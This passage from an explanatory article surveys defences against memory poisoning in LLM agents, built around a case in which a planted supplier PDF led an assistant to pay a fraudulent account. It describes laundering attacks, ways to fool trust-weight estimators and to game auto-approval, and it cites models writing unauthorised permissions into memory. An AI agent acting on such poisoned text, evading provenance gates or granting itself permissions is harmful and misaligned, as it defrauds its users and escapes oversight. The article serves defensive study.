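Each entry has a label, where 0 means trusted and 3 means the text came from outside. When the agent attempts a sensitive action, a gate checks the labels of the entries that led to it. The gate can block the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entry and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single value, such as an account number from an untrusted note, with the one given in a trusted bill.

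The weights are the weak point, at least when a second model estimates them. In one of the paper's tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, so it is 0.31 at the fourth rewrite and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the entry loses its untrusted label at the fifth rewrite. By default, an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker can get a hostile entry counted as trusted by fooling the second model into giving low weights. An owner can prevent this by giving every parent full weight, but many harmless entries will then be labelled untrusted.

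Most of the evidence for MemLineage comes from a scripted agent. In a small test with a real model that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, all six attacks worked without the defence and none worked with it.

### Authority bound to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a June 2026 paper by Yedidel Louck, objects to any defence that bases its decision on something the attacker can change. That includes the wording of an entry and a link to its parents. The paper considers three ways to launder outside text:

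- The agent summarises it, and the result reads like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats it, because the tool received the attacker's text as input.
- The attacker plants several items that seem to confirm each other.

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to an entry x, on the scale untrusted < agent < trusted, and let t(x) be the same entry after any series of these three steps. The defence is *malleable* if there is some x and some t for which

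D(t(x)) > D(x)

It is *non-malleable* if D(t(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and every t, meaning that laundering an entry can never raise its authority.

Louck's design, TMA-NM, relies on a monitor, ordinary software that runs outside the model. When an entry arrives, the monitor records its origin based on the channel it came through, never its wording. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, and the agent's own notes can serve as information. Outside text can do neither on its own, although the agent can still mention it in an answer along with its origin. Anything derived from outside text stays untrusted, even if a trusted tool produced it.

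Before a consequential action, the monitor checks where the critical detail, such as the account to be paid, came from. If it came from untrusted text, the action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and covers the tool, the value and the amount, so changing the account number afterwards cancels it.

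This would have stopped the payment in June. The invoice with the new account number and the reply from the address in the PDF were both outside text, so the assistant would have had to ask someone, whatever the wiki page said about email.

Louck modelled the design as a small system with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources, and had a program check every state the system can reach. Within that model:

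1. Any gate that decides from content, or from a link derived from content, lets some attack through. The program found one in three steps: write untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. If the monitor doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing, an attack also gets through.
3. With fixed origins and the two exceptions above, none of the 3,270 reachable states breaks the security rule.

A further argument, partly checked by machine and partly by hand, extends the third result to any number of entries and sessions.

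The third result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model allows an action under exactly the condition that the security rule requires. Still, it shows that an attacker can't use laundering to get around the rule. Whether a real system can apply the rule depends on three assumptions: the monitor always has the true origin, the attacker doesn't control the channel through which the user gives approval, and the trusted sources are independent. The monitor also has to trace each value to its source text. That is hard if an agent assembles an account number from several notes, and Louck leaves full tracking to future work.

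The main test used eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column averages the three kinds of laundering.

| Defence | Direct attacks that led to the action | Laundered attacks that led to the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking parent entries | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session labels, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

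Louck wrote the rival defences as simplified versions of published ones. The version representing CaMeL and FIDES treats everything already in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail. Its 68% result shows why labels have to persist between sessions, but it doesn't measure how well CaMeL would work if it were extended to memory.

TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. On Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials against an unprotected agent, but none succeeded with TMA-NM, even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Each decision took about 1.3 microseconds, compared with roughly two seconds for a model acting as judge. The main drawback is that a person has to approve any important action that relies on an outside value, unless at least two trusted sources support that value.

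These checks work only if hostile code can't switch them off. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, argue that current safeguards are too exposed because they run in the same process as the agent. They propose a separate layer, like the kernel of an operating system, that the agent can't bypass. In their example, a hostile comment on a proposed code change gets into a summary, the summary goes into memory as trusted context, and another agent relies on it to release malicious code. Labels on memory would stop this attack if nothing inside the agent could edit them.

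### Who may promote an outside fact?

Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a purchasing assistant that could never act on what they say would be of little use. When Louck removed the route by which outside facts gain authority, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. Some person or system has to grant that authority, and attackers then have good reason to target that person or system.

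In a test with three models, no attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero. When the two sources had the same owner, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor counted them separately, and none did if it counted them as one.

Human reviewers can be just as dependent on each other. Suppose two employees would each wrongly approve 5% of false changes. If they check independently, both will approve only 0.25%. If the second mostly looks at whether the first has signed, both will approve close to 5%.

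Louck doesn't know how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions. They may not exist for a supplier's new bank account, so the decision would go to a person, who could still be misled by the false entry. For example, an employee in accounts who is asked to approve the new number might check the wiki for how the company verifies bank details, then follow the false email procedure there. The approval request should therefore show the company's actual rule and the phone number on file. Companies should also keep such requests rare, since Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts tire people and leave them open to manipulation.

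Records of approval can also be wrong. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* points out that an origin label can show that a message came from the user, but not whether the software replayed an old message, changed the order or left one out. If an employee writes "Pay the new account" and then "Wait, I haven't phoned them yet", and the software drops the second message, the first is still genuine but wrongly appears to approve the payment. The paper's own gate requires all the user's messages from the session, in order. The paper also cites work in which models recorded in memory permissions that nobody had given, even without an attack. Ordinary software should therefore keep the record of approvals, rather than a model writing them in its notes.

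### Checking entries when the agent reads them

GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, checks each memory against the code before using it. Each memory cites specific lines of code (GitHub, 2026, *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*). For example, an agent might notice that three files must always have the same version number, and save that fact with the three locations. A later agent receives the memory in its prompt, with an instruction to open those locations before relying on it. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version.

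To test this, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all test cases, but doesn't say how many cases there were. The bad citations made these memories fairly easy to catch. A memory would be harder to catch if it cited a real line that an attacker had added, such as a misleading comment in an accepted change. The model could also skip the check, which is only an instruction.

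GitHub's other figures measure usefulness. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory.

This approach suits code because a repository is the best authority on its own contents, but a supplier's PDF is not the best authority on the manufacturer's rules. MemTxn, described in *When Evidence Changes* (2026), has the same limit because it accepts an update if the new value appears in the cited evidence. To address this, the manufacturer would need to require every payment procedure to cite the company's own payment rules.

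### Separate stores, expiry dates and human review

OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06. In OWASP's post on MemoryTrap, a co-lead of that entry describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. The entry gives nine prevention guidelines. *OWASP ASI06*, a page from the security vendor PointGuard AI, has a shorter list: checking content before saving it, separating memory by user and customer, scoring entries by provenance, letting unverified entries decay, and having people review high-risk ones.

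Separate stores probably take the least work to add of these. Copilot creates memories for a repository only from the work of people with write access to it, and uses them only on that repository. VS Code's documentation describes an experimental option that keeps facts about the repository among the project's files, where developers could review them like other changes.

The manufacturer could keep its payment procedures in a folder that the assistant can read but only the finance department can edit, and have the assistant open that folder before every payment. The PDF could still change the supplier's page, but the assistant would have a simple rule to follow the protected folder when the two conflict. This doesn't require tracking labels, but someone has to decide in advance which subjects belong in the protected folder.

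Expiry dates limit how long a planted entry can stay in the store. GitHub (2026) announced in *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* that Copilot's memories expire after 28 days. The email procedure stayed in the store for about three months, so a 28-day limit could have removed it. But GitHub also encourages agents to save a memory again when its citations check out and it seems useful, which restarts the 28 days. In the wiki, the April table would expire later than the page it came from. A derived page should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources, just as it inherits the lowest trust level. Expiry also deletes true entries, so it suits facts that the agent can easily find again.

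*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes a human approval step. A proposed entry stays hidden from searches until a reviewer has seen how it differs from what is already stored and accepted it. This step applies only if the agent requests it or a policy rule requires it. A deceived agent may not request it, so an owner should rely on the rule. An optional feature approves writes automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision several times, which an attacker could exploit by sending a run of harmless changes first.

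Copilot's agents save memories without waiting for review, though repository owners can review and delete them afterwards. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that these subscribers no longer have to opt in, so some owners may have memories to review without having turned the feature on.

### Repairing the wiki

Suppose the manufacturer discovers the fraud in July. The PDF led the assistant to change 12 pages in March, and three later pages drew on those: the April table, a guide for new buyers and a page for the bookkeeping firm. Deleting the PDF would leave all 15 pages unchanged, and the company would lose the document it needs for comparison. It should instead move the PDF to a place where no agent reads it.

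| What the company does | What it repairs | What it misses or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the PDF | Nothing in the wiki | All 15 pages |
| Deletes the supplier's page | One page | The other 14, and everything true on that page |
| Undoes the March change through the version history | The 12 pages | The three later pages, and possibly newer edits to the 12 |
| Restores the whole wiki to the day before the PDF arrived | All 15 pages | Every true fact added since March |
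| Follows a record of derivation | Whatever the record leads to | Pages whose links the record lacks |

Restoring pages from version history works well if the assistant saved one version per document and nobody has edited the pages since. After four months, some pages will have newer prices or contacts, and someone will have to merge those changes into the restored pages by hand. Someone reading the history would also have no reason to suspect the April table, because the assistant saved it separately and the table doesn't mention the PDF.

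A record of derivation stores, for each page or sentence, which texts the model used to write it. With both records, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Suspend payments to new accounts and hide the 15 pages from the assistant.
2. Start from the PDF and follow the links to the 12 pages, and from those to the other three.
3. On each page, mark the sentences that depend only on the PDF. Most of them concern delivery times and may be true, so ask Tarn Fixings to confirm them.
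4. Rewrite the 12 pages from the remaining sources, and only then the three that drew on them. In the opposite order, the assistant could copy the false procedure back into the table.
5. Rebuild the index and correct copies elsewhere, such as the bookkeeping firm's bundle and the entries in a company catalogue.

The record has to be nearly complete for this to work. If each of the 15 links independently has a 0.9 probability of being in the record, the chance that the record leads to all 15 pages is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. At 0.99, the chance is 86%. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise notes that rollback in general reaches only the descendants somebody has discovered. A summary or shared file that nobody found can bring the false claim back later. The survey therefore recommends that users and auditors be able to reopen a repair that the system has marked as finished.

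The right repair also depends on what was affected. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that follows the derivation record automatically. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries, index entries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from surviving sources. It logs reversible actions as needing reversal and records the rest as permanent effects. The June payment may be permanent, and repairing the wiki won't recover the money.

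### How well do repairs work?

Repair received little attention until recently. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites another survey that calls verified forgetting an open problem, because incomplete deletion leaves content behind.

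Munirathinam reports that the provenance field in his format helped most in recovering a poisoned store. An owner who knows which source was bad can remove everything that came from it without having to recognise each false entry. Both the format and the benchmark are his own, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, measured repair after an agent had acted on a bad memory. Their 150 cases cover shopping, travel and customer support, with GPT-4o as the agent. The memories were poisoned, out of date, taken from the wrong user or distorted by summarising. Every method started with the faulty memories already identified, so the test leaves out the hard job of finding them.

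Their own method traces what depended on the faulty memory and keeps anything with other support. It then reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. A case counts as recovered if the new answer is right. They then asked the same question again in a fresh session with the repaired store, to see whether the error came back. The last column of the table is the product of the two results.

| Repair method | Recovered | Error came back, among recovered cases | Recovered and stayed right |
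|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Have a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

Both kinds of deletion did badly because they left the false claims and tool results from the failed run in place. Clearing the memory also destroyed every true entry. The main method recovered the most cases, but fewer of them stayed correct than when a model decided what to repair. Rerunning nearly everything gave the most lasting repairs but needed 24 model calls per case, against 5.7 for the selective version. For a page about payments, the extra calls are surely worth making.

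The test barely measured how well the method handles pages derived from other pages. The method examined 143 derived memories, found other support for 141 and quarantined none. Its standard for support is also lenient, since one unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of the entry. The Tarn Fixings page would pass because it lists older documents alongside the PDF, so the email procedure would stay. To repair its wiki this way, a company needs references for individual sentences.

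The manufacturer can use the researchers' second question as a final check. Once the pages are clean, it could switch off payments, start a fresh session, and give the assistant a test invoice with a new account number to see whether it follows the phone procedure or uses the email address.
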